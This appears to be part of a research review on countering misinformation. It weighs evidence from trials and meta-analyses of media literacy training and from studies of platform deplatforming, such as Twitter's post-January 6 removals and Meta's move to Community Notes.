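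Schools can't reach adults who left them decades ago, and the average heavy sharer in the 2020 Twitter study was 58. *Citizens Versus the Internet* therefore recommends adding simple habits taken from fact-checkers' methods, which should become as automatic as washing one's hands. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* summarizes a 2022 study by Ryan Moore and Jeffrey Hancock of an online course for Americans aged 60 and over. Among the 143 people who took the course, the chance of looking something up before judging a headline rose from 4 to 71 percent, and the chance of telling fake news from true news rose from 64 to 85 percent. Among the 238 people in the control group, the chance of telling them apart rose only from 55 to 57 percent. But the control group started nine points lower, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much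 they wanted to learn.

### What discernment and effect size mean

In most trials, participants rate the accuracy of a mix of true and false headlines. Discernment is the average rating of the true headlines minus the average rating of the false ones. For example, someone who rates true headlines 2.8 on average and false ones 2.1 on a four-point scale has a discernment of 0.7. Someone who gives every headline the same rating, high or low, scores zero.

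*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) used such a scale to test the Facebook tips on 4,907 Americans just after the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers showed the tips to a randomly chosen group, then asked everyone to rate the accuracy of headlines. People who saw the tips rated false headlines 0.196 points lower than the control group did, and mainstream headlines 0.046 points lower, so discernment rose by about 0.15 points. The researchers describe this as a 26.5 percent improvement, which implies a rise from about 0.55 to about 0.70. People who saw the tips rated false headlines as accurate 24 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent in the control group.

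A drop of 0.196 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's ratings vary. The standardized effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Here the standard deviation was about one point, so d was 0.20. Because d does not depend on the scale, researchers can use it to compare trials that measured different things in different ways. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means that the average trained person did better than 58 percent of untrained people, compared with 50 percent if training had no effect.

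### Where the Facebook tips worked and where they did not

Only 66 percent of the American group could answer questions about the tips afterwards. If the tips had no effect on the rest, they lowered belief among that 66 percent by 0.196 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.30 points. The tips worked about equally well on headlines that favored people's own party and on headlines that favored the other one, which suggests that people did not simply use them as an excuse to reject unwelcome news.

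The same researchers tested a shorter list of six tips in India around the 2019 general election. They surveyed 3,273 Hindi speakers online, three quarters of them college graduates. With the tips, respondents rated false headlines accurate 44 percent of the time, down from 49 percent. The effect on false headlines (d = 0.11) was about half the size of the American one, and discernment rose by about 17 percent. Only 28 percent of respondents could answer the questions about the tips, but their estimated drop in belief was 0.47 points, more than for Americans who had taken in the tips. The difficulty in this sample seems to have been getting people to take in the tips.

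Interviewers read headlines aloud to 3,744 people picked at random from the voter rolls of four mostly rural constituencies in Uttar Pradesh. Only 6 percent were college graduates and 11 percent used WhatsApp, compared with 90 percent of the online sample. The tips had no measurable effect on them, even though they rated 62 percent of false headlines as accurate and so needed help more. The effect among the WhatsApp users in this group was similar to the one online, but there were too few of them to be sure. Van der Linden and colleagues cite another result from India, where an hour-long course did not help people recognize health misinformation.

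Guess, Lerner and colleagues also used records of Americans' web browsing to estimate how much the tips would matter for the news that people actually read. By their estimate, the tips would raise the share of stories that people judge correctly from 62.9 to 64.6 percent, and lower the share that come from dubious sources and are believed from 6.1 to 4.9 percent. The gains are small because Americans get most of their news from well-known mainstream outlets. The average reader would believe one fewer dubious story for about every 80 stories read, which is Rose's prevention paradox again. The estimate also assumes that the effect lasts, but in the United States more than half of it had gone after about three weeks.

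### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. *Can Media Literacy Intervention Improve Fake News Credibility Assessment?* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combined 33 studies with 36,256 participants. Fendt and colleagues combined 64 studies of training in judging sources, from one-line prompts to long school courses. Some of the analyses give Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples. The last column of the table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

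| Analysis | What it measured | Effect size | Untrained people whom the average trained person outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Belief in misinformation | 0.27 | 61% |
| Huang and colleagues | Discernment | 0.76 | 78% |
| Huang and colleagues | Sharing of misinformation | 1.04 | 85% |
| Huang and colleagues | All outcomes together | 0.60 | 73% |
| Lu and colleagues | Judging the credibility of fake news | 0.53 | 70% |
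| Fendt and colleagues | Judging the credibility of sources | 0.42 | 66% |

These results strongly support training, though it would be odd if training had little effect on what people believe but nearly four times as much on what they share. The belief figure is close to the result of the large American trial of the Facebook tips, but the researchers in that trial did not find enough evidence that the tips changed people's intention to share false stories. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that studies of health literacy that found no effect often stay unpublished, which makes the average of published studies too high. If the same happens with studies of misinformation, the larger figures in the table are probably too high as well.

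The analyses also looked for conditions under which training works better or worse. Huang and colleagues found larger effects for several sessions than for one, for college students than for adults recruited through crowdsourcing sites, and in cultures where people are less comfortable with uncertainty. Lu and colleagues found that games worked best, and that participants' age and gender, the channel of the training and the country's level of development made no difference. The finding on development is hard to reconcile with the null result in rural Uttar Pradesh, and may only mean that few studies have included people like the participants there.

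Fendt and colleagues found the largest effects for lateral reading. Training also worked better in schools and universities, and when people practiced on the open internet instead of prepared documents. But results varied widely. The effect of a new study of the same kind should fall between −0.33 and 1.17 (the 95 percent prediction interval). If effects follow a bell curve, about one such training in seven would leave people slightly worse at judging sources than no training.

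### Lateral reading and online search in Germany

The newest large trial tested lateral reading on ordinary adults instead of students. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, published in *Psychological Science* in July 2026, reports a randomized experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones. Another learned to search online to judge whether a specific claim was credible. These methods correspond to the source and claim steps in the DC Weekly example. A control group received neither training.

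Both kinds of training improved discernment a little, but some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, a trial this large would usually detect an effect of 0.13 or more. The gains were therefore probably well below the average of 0.42 that Fendt and colleagues found across many kinds of training, much of it in schools and universities.

Behavioral measures suggested that both trained groups also searched for information more, so they seem to have used what they were taught and not just become more cautious in their ratings. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while online search raised trust in trustworthy ones. This makes sense because people who look up a bad outlet tend to find criticism of it, and people who look up a true claim tend to find reputable outlets reporting it. A course that taught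 both methods might have both effects, but the trial did not test the combination. Neither kind of training showed signs of backfiring.

Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer measurably better than the control group, so the trial provides no evidence that the benefit lasted beyond the first session. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this, because discernment had improved in all groups, including the control group. Taking the first test may have made untrained people more careful, or the second test may have been easier.

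An exploratory analysis found that supporters of populist radical-right parties had the lowest discernment before the training. Advocates of general training see this as a reason to teach everyone, since a course for the whole population can reach these people without singling them out by party.

### Which kinds of training have the best support

Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, reviewed 80 experiments from journal articles up to the end of 2022. They concluded that success depended more on what a study measured than on the kind of training. They counted how many of the tests showed a statistically significant improvement:

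| What the study measured | Improvement | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Judging false items correctly | 40 | 11 |
| Discernment | 9 | 2 |
| Intention to like, comment on or share misinformation | 13 | 4 |
| Beliefs about the topic | 10 | 14 |
| Attitudes toward the topic | 4 | 9 |
| Other intentions, such as getting vaccinated | 4 | 6 |
| Actual behavior | 0 | 1 |

Training usually helped people recognize a false item, but in more than half of the tests it did not measurably protect their beliefs or attitudes on the subject. General training, such as tips, changed beliefs in none of three tests. Droog and colleagues connect this with the known tendency of claims to keep influencing people after they learn the claims are false. They recommend teaching people to dismiss unreliable material early, because studying it closely may let it persuade them. Lateral reading fits this advice better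 than most methods, since the reader leaves the article almost at once.

The counts may make training look weaker than it is. The median experiment had 517 participants, and the median number of groups was three. An experiment of that size would usually fail to detect an effect as small as that of the Facebook tips (0.20), and so would be counted as "no clear effect".

Direct comparisons are better evidence of which kind of training works best, but they are rare. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* describes an online experiment with 1,336 people that compared five kinds, including reading general warnings, learning to correct other people's posts, learning to look for signs in the content itself, such as odd formatting, and learning to consult outside sources. Consulting outside sources worked best. It lowered belief in false news and raised trust in true news,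 while looking for signs in the content made people doubt both. Outside information can show that a source is honest or dishonest, but odd formatting can only raise suspicion.

Teaching people to look for signs of automation can also make them worse at detecting it. Anstead and colleagues describe a Spanish workshop that taught 55 young adults to recognize bots on Twitter. Afterwards, the participants used more criteria but identified bots slightly less accurately, especially when the criteria were complicated. A study of 55 people is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about courses that teach people to spot AI-written text by its style, since the signs can change with every new model.

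The case for games is less certain than Lu and colleagues' result suggests. Anstead and colleagues cite an online experiment with 2,159 people in which players of *Bad News* became better at recognizing manipulative techniques without becoming more skeptical of real news. But Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that playing it helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones. Recognizing a technique may not be enough to tell whether a story is true. Van der Linden and colleagues still recommend prebunking as the first line of defense, with regular reminders because its effect fades.

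Evidence about the length of training is mixed. Huang and colleagues' result favors several sessions, and van der Linden and colleagues cite a review of 28 health courses in which courses of five hours or more were more likely to work than those under an hour. But they also cite an eight-week online course on health literacy that had no effect at the end or six months later. Long courses usually need the cooperation of schools or governments, so a country that chose them would probably train fewer people.

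Two wider reviews are cautious about the overall evidence. Gopalan, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Countermeasures to misinformation*, reviewed 398 articles and reports and concluded that media literacy programs show some promise, but mostly against online misinformation. Anstead and colleagues reviewed 159 studies published between 2011 and March 2021. They favor training that makes people think consciously and critically about what they read, but many of the studies they describe were tiny. In one, 14 Austrian schoolchildren took a three-day workshop on health information and afterwards understood better how to find it online, but experts rated only 10 percent of the websites the children opened as good or fair.

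The evidence is also limited outside rich countries. About two thirds of the experiments in Droog and colleagues' review took place in North America or Europe. Only 13 of the 80 experiments followed people over a longer period, and only two measured behavior. Nearly all of this research predates the wide use of generative AI, so it mostly tested people on human-written text.

### Whether people lack the skill or the habit

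One objection to media literacy training is that people may already have most of the skill it is supposed to teach. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of experiments with 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news that fact-checkers had exposed, with a gap of 1.12 standard deviations. They were also slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. The meta-analysis therefore recommends working on people's motivation, or prompting them to use the skills they have, instead of teaching them how to spot false news.

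Supporters can reply that the experiments used stories fact-checkers had already identified as false, which may be easier to recognize than a fluent article on a site like DC Weekly. They can also answer that people can learn habits. Before the course, most participants in the study of older Americans could tell many fake headlines from true ones, but only 4 percent looked anything up.

But building a habit in a course is easier than keeping it up while scrolling through a feed. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for academic librarians, accepts that lateral reading can work but argues that it depends on students' willpower just when habit, loyalty to a favorite creator and the platform's algorithm all work against it. It proposes that librarians help students change which accounts and sources they see. For people who already have the skills, Droog and colleagues suggest a short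 reminder to check an article's source, shown just before they are likely to see doubtful content.

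## Whether removing heavy sharers reduces what others see

The best-documented real test of removing heavy sharers began on January 8, 2021, two days after supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol. Twitter suspended Trump and removed about 70,000 other accounts, including those of prominent conservative activists and supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory who had spread false claims about the 2020 election. The people it removed had shared far more misinformation than most users, although Twitter did not rank accounts by the number of links they had posted, as the simulations do.

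### The weeks after the Capitol attack

McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, matched more than 500,000 active US Twitter users to voter records and counted their links to sites known for misinformation. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, a press release about the study, Twitter removed 1,361 of these users between January 8 and 12. They made up fewer than one in 400 of the panel but had posted 24 percent of its misinformation, so the average removed account had posted more than 100 times as much as the average account that stayed.

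The researchers treated the removals as a natural experiment, an event they did not arrange but could analyze somewhat like an experiment. They looked at how sharing changed around the date of the removals, and at people who had followed the removed accounts. Misinformation fell sharply. The removed accounts could no longer post, and their followers also shared less of it afterwards. The effect on followers could be large, because 26.4 percent of the remaining panel members had followed at least one removed account. Simulations that only delete the heavy sharers' own posts leave this effect out.

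Many misinformation sharers whom Twitter had not removed also left. *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a University of California release, reports that the panel included about 600 people in the top 0.1 percent of misinformation sharers and their number fell by more than half. Of the roughly 650 panel members who had shared QAnon content, about 200 remained two weeks later.

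McCabe and colleagues say they cannot determine how much of the fall the removals caused, because the removals came so soon after the attack. Some people may have stopped sharing claims of election fraud because the violence shocked them, or because Congress confirmed Joe Biden's victory on January 7 and the claims no longer had a purpose. Comparing followers with other users only partly solves this problem, since people who followed Trump or QAnon accounts probably reacted to the attack differently from everyone else.

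In *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, Miller and Hendrix (2024) note that misinformation fell immediately after the 2016 election but stayed high after the 2020 election until January 6. So the fall in January 2021 was not just the end of a decline that had begun in November. It could still have been the usual decline after an election, delayed by two months because the losing side disputed the result.

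*How online misinformation works* (2025) notes that Twitter identified only some of the people who spread misinformation, so a more thorough removal might have achieved more.

### Two years of vaccine tweets

Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, reached a much less favorable conclusion. They collected over 400 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, posted by 6.7 million accounts between February 2020 and December 2022. Twitter began removing false claims about vaccines in December 2020 and carried out the mass removal in January 2021. In March 2021 it adopted a "five strikes" rule, which warned accounts that kept posting medical misinformation and eventually removed them. It stopped enforcing these rules in November 2022.

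The researchers used software to sort accounts into 25 communities whose members often retweeted one another. One contained prominent American vaccine skeptics, another contained Trump's account, and others consisted of people who promoted vaccines. For each community, the researchers fitted a statistical model to data from before a policy and used it to forecast what would have happened without the policy. Then they compared the forecast with what happened, and checked whether a similar community that Twitter was not targeting had changed in the same way. This method is called a comparative interrupted time series.

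The communities that Twitter most directly targeted shrank, but others grew. The table shows the odds that a vaccine tweet came from each community between March 2021 and November 2022, relative to the forecast. A value of 1 means the odds matched the forecast.

| Community | Odds relative to forecast |
|---|---|
| Right-wing leaders, including Trump | 0.36 |
| Prominent US vaccine skeptics | 0.78 |
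| Right-wing commentators | 2.74 |
| Right-wing influencers | 3.58 |

Skeptical communities' share of the sampled tweets rose from about 25 percent before the policies to about 60 percent by the end of 2022. Their retweet rate also rose, from about one per 500 followers to one per 200. Even among the accounts that Twitter had targeted, the remaining tweets drew more retweets per follower than forecast and linked to less reliable sites.

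Broniatowski and colleagues attribute this to Twitter's design. Anyone can retweet anyone, and skeptical communities were closely connected with one another and with the American political right. When Twitter removed an account, its readers could easily find similar material from a connected account. The researchers expect content moderation to work better on Reddit, where discussions happen in separate communities, and worse on Bluesky and Mastodon, which resemble Twitter.

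The rise from 25 to 60 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a rise in skeptics' share of the tweets, not necessarily in the number they post. If skeptics post 25 vaccine tweets a day and everyone else posts 75, and the others then drop to 17, the skeptics' share rises to about 60 percent even though they still post 25. Something like this is plausible, because many supporters of the vaccines had less reason to discuss them once they were vaccinated, while opponents were still fighting vaccine mandates.

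Broniatowski and colleagues consider it highly implausible that an outside event hid the effect of a successful policy, because the event would have had to start when the policy did, affect only the skeptical communities, and last two years. But vaccination began in the same month as the first policy, and it could have affected the two sides differently for years. The researchers themselves describe their results as associations. A changing share cannot explain why skeptics' tweets drew more retweets per follower or linked to worse sites, so those two results are harder to dismiss. Twitter's removal of followers could have raised retweets per follower, but the researchers found that this did not fully explain the increase.

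As a second check, they used Twitter's monthly figures on suspended accounts and deleted tweets to predict each community's activity in the following month. The results were largely the same. This makes it less likely that activity by skeptics caused the suspensions, though a wave of skepticism lasting several months could have increased both the activity and the suspensions.

### How both studies can be right

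McCabe and colleagues counted links to unreliable sites on any subject, posted by American voters up to February 2021. Most of the growth that Broniatowski and colleagues found came later and concerned only vaccines. Misinformation on Twitter could have fallen sharply in January 2021 and then partly recovered as other accounts took over the audience. In that case, McCabe and colleagues would have measured the fall, and Broniatowski and colleagues the recovery in one subject.

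Neither study can show how much misinformation Twitter would have carried in 2022 if it had removed no one. McCabe and colleagues did not follow the panel long enough, and Broniatowski and colleagues have only a forecast, which becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the data. Both studies also measure what people posted, so they give only indirect evidence of what others saw.

The researchers also disagree about the accounts closest to the removed ones. McCabe and colleagues found that followers shared less misinformation, while Broniatowski and colleagues found that related communities became more active. Both could happen if followers retweeted less at first because their favorite sources were gone, and then found new ones. If so, a platform would have to keep removing accounts to keep the benefit, as Rose suspected was true of high-risk strategies in general.

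### How the users who stayed reacted

Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, studied whether the January 2021 removals pushed the remaining users toward the political extremes. They had surveyed Twitter users around the 2020 election, asking for their account names and how liberal or conservative they considered themselves. They then collected the respondents' tweets from 2020 and 2021 and estimated each account's daily political position from the news sites it linked to.

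For comparison, they matched 762 of these people with Reddit users who had shared similar news in 2020. Reddit users saw the same news about the Capitol attack, but Reddit did no comparable mass removal at the time.

Twitter users moved further apart immediately after the removals, by about the difference between the *Washington Post* and the more left-leaning HuffPost. Within a few weeks, they returned to their earlier level of extremity and continued to move toward the center. The matched Reddit users became less extreme at once, and their longer-term trend did not change. This suggests that the removals, and not just the news, caused the brief reaction on Twitter, although the two platforms have different users and the match relied only on the news people shared.

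The later moderation is less certain because the researchers could track only people who kept posting news links. By April 2022, 443 of their 1,778 accounts were no longer active, and conservatives were more likely to have left. If the angriest users left, the average remaining user would look more moderate even if nobody had changed their mind. News links also indicate a user's political leaning, not whether the stories are true. The study is still useful evidence against the idea that mass removals permanently radicalize the remaining users.

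### When other users fill the gap

A simulation avoids the problem of the Capitol attack, because researchers can run the same network with and without a ban. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, did this in several steps:

1. They took 819,952 tweets and retweets about COVID-19 vaccines by 74,234 Italian-speaking users, posted between December 2020 and November 2021. They rated the linked sites with NewsGuard's scores and classed those below a threshold as low-quality.
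2. They built a model in which simulated users write posts or reshare posts from their feeds. Each feed mixes posts by accounts the user follows with popular posts by strangers.
3. They adjusted the model until it resembled the Italian data. In the simulation, 42 percent of actions were reshares, compared with 45 percent in reality, and activity was almost as unequal between users.
4. They ranked users with four detection methods and removed them in order from both the real and the simulated data. Low-quality reshares fell at similar rates in both, so the simulation seems to concentrate influence in about the same way as Twitter did.
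5. They created 30 networks of 50,000 users and ran each for 306 simulated days. On day 186 they banned the five highest-ranked users and let everyone else carry on.
6. They compared the result with a static estimate, for which they ran the same network without a ban and afterwards deleted what the five users had done since day 186.

Earlier studies, including the suspension test in the 2020 voter panel, used the static method, which leaves out other users' reactions. In the simulation, users see other posts in place of the banned accounts' posts, and may reshare low-quality ones.

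The table shows by how many percentage points each ban reduced the low-quality share of daily activity.

| How the researchers chose the five users | Static estimate | With other users reacting |
|---|---|---|
| TASH-Index | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Random forest | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Repost count | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Coordination centrality | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The TASH-Index is a version of the h-index that gives more weight to recent activity, and random forest is a machine-learning method that combines many features of an account's behavior. Both methods were effective, but other users' resharing canceled 21 percent of the predicted reduction for the TASH-Index and 12 percent for random forest. The second figure was only just statistically significant. If the same offsets applied to the 67 percent cut predicted for the 2020 voter panel, the real cut would still be large, at about 53 to 59 percent.

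The other two methods hardly worked. Coordination centrality identifies accounts that reshare the same things, and the repost count appears to measure how often an account reshares low-quality posts. Banning five such users achieves little because other people would have seen most of those posts anyway. The heavy sharers in the 2020 voter panel also mostly retweeted, so a platform might have to remove a great many of them to match the effect of removing a few accounts that write the posts.

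Even the best choice of accounts to remove becomes less effective over time. In the Italian data, the five most influential spreaders drew about 65 percent of low-quality reshares on the day after the ban date but about 40 percent four months later. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* also raises the possibility that smaller accounts share enough to keep misinformation spreading after the large ones are removed.

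The true offset could be larger than the simulation implies, because banned users could not return under new names and no new users joined. The size of the offset also depends on the measure. Verdolotti and colleagues counted the pairs of users in which one reshared the other's low-quality posts. The static estimate for the TASH-Index was a fall of 36 percent, but the actual fall in the simulation was 11 percent, so by this measure reactions canceled more than two thirds of the effect. The simulated users also followed only three accounts each on average, and outside news events did not influence them. Verdolotti and colleagues expect the pattern to recur on other platforms, but not necessarily the exact numbers.

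### Late removals and weak deterrence

Platforms often act too late to prevent much exposure. In *Too Little, Too Late*, Shahi and Mejova (2025) examined 500 tweets about the war in Ukraine that fact-checkers had found false or partly false, and that had received 877,579 retweets. In May 2024, more than a year after the last of these tweets was posted, 84 percent were still online, and Twitter had suspended only 26 of the 428 accounts that posted them. When Twitter did act, most of the retweeting had usually already happened.

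Removing an account can also deter other people from sharing false claims if they fear losing their own. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, looked for such effects in a decade of Twitter data on false claims about cancer. Most of Twitter's measures had lasting effects on bots and their activity, but the researchers found no clear deterrent effect on humans. Nearly all the heavy sharers in the 2020 voter panel were human, so platforms probably can't count on deterring most heavy sharers and would have to remove them or limit their reach.

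### Where removed users go

People who lose their accounts can move to platforms with looser rules. Manoel Ribeiro, a researcher on content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that increased sharing elsewhere might offset the drop in sharing on Twitter after January 2021.

The strongest evidence for this concern comes from his own work. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, studied Parler, a social network popular with the far right. Parler went offline on January 11, 2021, when Amazon stopped hosting it. They had records of the sites and apps that 112,705 Americans visited, so they could also see people who read without posting. They compared people who had used Parler in December 2020 with similar people who had used other fringe platforms, such as Gab and Rumble.

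After the shutdown, Parler users' chance of visiting another fringe platform on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 points on phones. This made up for the lost visits to Parler, so their total use of fringe platforms did not fall significantly.

But shutting down a whole platform differs from removing single accounts. Amazon forced Parler's writers and readers to leave together, and they could meet again elsewhere. When Twitter removes a heavy sharer, the followers can stay, and many will never look for that person on another site. In Buntain and Snegovaya's sample, 16 people linked to Gab, BitChute or Parler before the January removals and 23 did afterwards, but only two of them did so more than ten times.

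People who lose their accounts often move to another platform. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied Gettr, a Twitter imitation founded in July 2021 that attracted many people banned from Twitter. It compared 454 verified Gettr users whose Twitter accounts had been suspended with 1,588 who were still on Twitter. On an average day, 53 percent of the banned group were active on Gettr, compared with 10 percent of the other group. The two groups posted similar content to the same audience, so the banned users probably used Gettr more because they had no better alternative.

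Their audience on Gettr was small, however. About 785,000 users had ever posted, and only 4 percent of ordinary users were active on an average day. Many people followed the podcaster Joe Rogan to the platform in January 2022, but he left ten days later and many of them left too.

Other evidence suggests that removed people lose much of their audience. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming reduces overall attention to online figures* describes a study of 101 influencers in which attention to the banned person had fallen by 64 percent on Google and 43 percent on Wikipedia after one year. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* followed two communities that moved to Voat, a similar site, after Reddit banned them. Over the next six months, their members generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit.

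Data on migration between platforms rarely show that a particular person moved. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) counts posts about moving to Voat but cannot match accounts across the two sites, and some people who left may have gone elsewhere. On balance, migration reduces the benefit of removals for the people who move and may expose them to more extreme material, but it seems to undo only a small part of the benefit for the much larger number who stay.

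### The free speech objection

Most misinformation is legal, so a company that removes people for posting it decides who may take part in public debate. When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced the end of its US fact-checking program in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg argued that the system had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*, 2025). His colleague Joel Kaplan complained that too many people were wrongly landing in "Facebook jail" (FOX6, *Facebook fact-checking to be replaced with X-style community notes*, 2025).

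PolitiFact's *Meta ending third party fact checking partnership*, written by one of the program's fact-checkers, replies that fact-checkers never had the power to remove anything. Meta made those decisions, rarely removed posts, and exempted politicians' speech from fact-checking. This defends the fact-checkers well, but it doesn't answer the objection to removing people. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former Twitter policy official who was not surprised that the removals had worked, still described a system in which "a few policies and a couple of people" governed political speech worldwide.

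Supporters of removals can cite Daniel Kreiss, a media scholar at the University of North Carolina, who argued that platforms should protect the peaceful transfer of power when governments and parties fail to do so. His argument is a better reason for action in an emergency such as January 2021 than for permanent rules about vaccines or ordinary politics. For ordinary times, supporters can point to daily limits on retweets, which are milder than removals.

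*How online misinformation works* suggests that bans may also make people more credible to their audiences because of free speech concerns, even unjustified ones. Broniatowski and colleagues found that vaccine skeptics talked more about civil liberties and politics after Twitter introduced its rules. They tentatively suggest this could be a sign of backlash.

The rules also affect political sides unequally. Republicans were over-represented among the heavy sharers of 2020, so removing every heavy sharer regardless of party would have removed registered Republicans nearly four times as often as everyone else. Supporters reply that any neutral rule affects a group more if its members break it more often. The reply is sound if the list of unreliable sites is fair, which a platform could test by asking politically balanced groups of readers to rate those sites.

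But a fair rule can still have harmful political effects. If conservatives leave a platform because they believe it is biased, as some in Buntain and Snegovaya's sample may have done, the platform can no longer show them corrections or reliable news.

### Who still enforces such rules

The January 2021 removals would be hard to repeat today, because the largest American platforms have since abandoned many of the rules behind them. Twitter restored Trump's account in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, and stopped enforcing its rules on medical misinformation a few days later. In September 2025, Google told the US Congress that YouTube would give creators a chance to rejoin if it had terminated their channels for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 and election rules that it had since dropped.

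Meta ended fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and with it the penalties for repeated false posts. PPC Land's *Meta ends fact checking program in favor of community notes* (2025) quotes Kaplan as saying that the new system would come "with no penalties attached". Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) describes the replacement as user-written notes, similar to those on X. A note appears below a misleading post only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. It has no consequences for the account that posted, so the system does not target heavy sharers.

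The notes also cover few posts. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that 1.4 million American contributors had produced just over 50,000 notes in a year and a half. Meta says more than 200 million people in the US saw at least one note in July 2026, so a few notes can reach many people. But *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on only 3 percent of the Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

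Meta still pays fact-checkers outside the United States, but this may not last. In September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company to keep both fact-checking and notes, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

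TikTok kept stricter rules for longer. Its 2025 guidelines still banned misinformation that could cause significant harm, and the company could ban accounts that repeatedly broke its rules.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and, if they continue, to suspend them for a reasonable period. Because most misinformation is legal, this duty covers few heavy sharers. Platforms must also explain a suspension and let the user appeal, which answers part of the objection about mistakes. Those with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create for public debate and elections. The law leaves them to choose the measures, which could include removing heavy sharers, limiting their reach or changing the ranking software.

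## Whether literacy training changes belief and sharing in daily life

In most experiments on media literacy training, participants rate headlines a few minutes after a lesson. Outside the laboratory, people may scroll past the lesson, forget it, or share a false story weeks later without thinking. *Beyond the headlines*, an article on this research, therefore separates efficacy (success in laboratory studies) from effectiveness (impact in the real world) and lists too much laboratory research among the field's problems.

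### Sharper judgment or more doubt

Media literacy training can seem to work when it has only made people suspicious of all news, since someone who doubts everything will believe few false stories. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate better discernment from general suspicion. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person tells true items from false ones, and response bias (c) measures how inclined the person is to reject items regardless of whether they are true.

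Both numbers come from the share of true headlines that people rate as accurate (the hit rate) and the share of false headlines they rate as accurate (the false alarm rate). The formulas first convert each share into a z-score, its position on a bell curve. A share of 50 percent has a z-score of 0, and 84 percent has a z-score of about 1.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

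A positive c means people reject true news more often than they accept false news, and a negative c means the opposite. Suppose a trusting group rates 90 percent of true headlines and 60 percent of false ones as accurate. The z-scores are 1.28 and 0.25, so d′ is 1.03 and c is −0.77. The table shows the group after two imaginary courses.

| | True headlines rated accurate | False headlines rated accurate | Discernment (difference) | d′ | c |
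|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| After course A | 78% | 40% | 38 points | 1.03 | −0.26 |
| After course B | 93% | 53% | 40 points | 1.40 | −0.78 |

The courses raise discernment by similar amounts, but course A only makes people warier, while course B teaches them to tell true from false. The difference matters because most news people see is true. If a person reads 95 true stories and five false ones, course A leads them to reject one more false story and about 11 more true ones. Course B leads them to accept about three more true stories and reject an average of 0.33 more false ones.

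*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) is Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay's plan to apply this method to the original data of many experiments. Their earlier meta-analysis had found that people already reject false news better than they accept true news. By June 2025 they had gathered 13 experiments with about 18,700 participants, listed in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025). Only four tested literacy training, and three of those were the American and Indian trials of the Facebook tips. Pfänder and Altay concluded that it was "not (yet) clear" whether such measures improve people's judgment or just make them more skeptical.

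The evidence is clearer for prebunking, though researchers disagreed about it at first. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed experiments with prebunking games in 2023 and concluded that the games did not help people tell true news from fake. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) then reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell the two apart. Stafford reports in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the earlier reanalysis covered just eight studies and that the later one found no added response bias. The larger analysis deserves more weight, even though one of its researchers, Sander van der Linden, is a leading advocate of prebunking. But it does not cover lists of tips or school courses.

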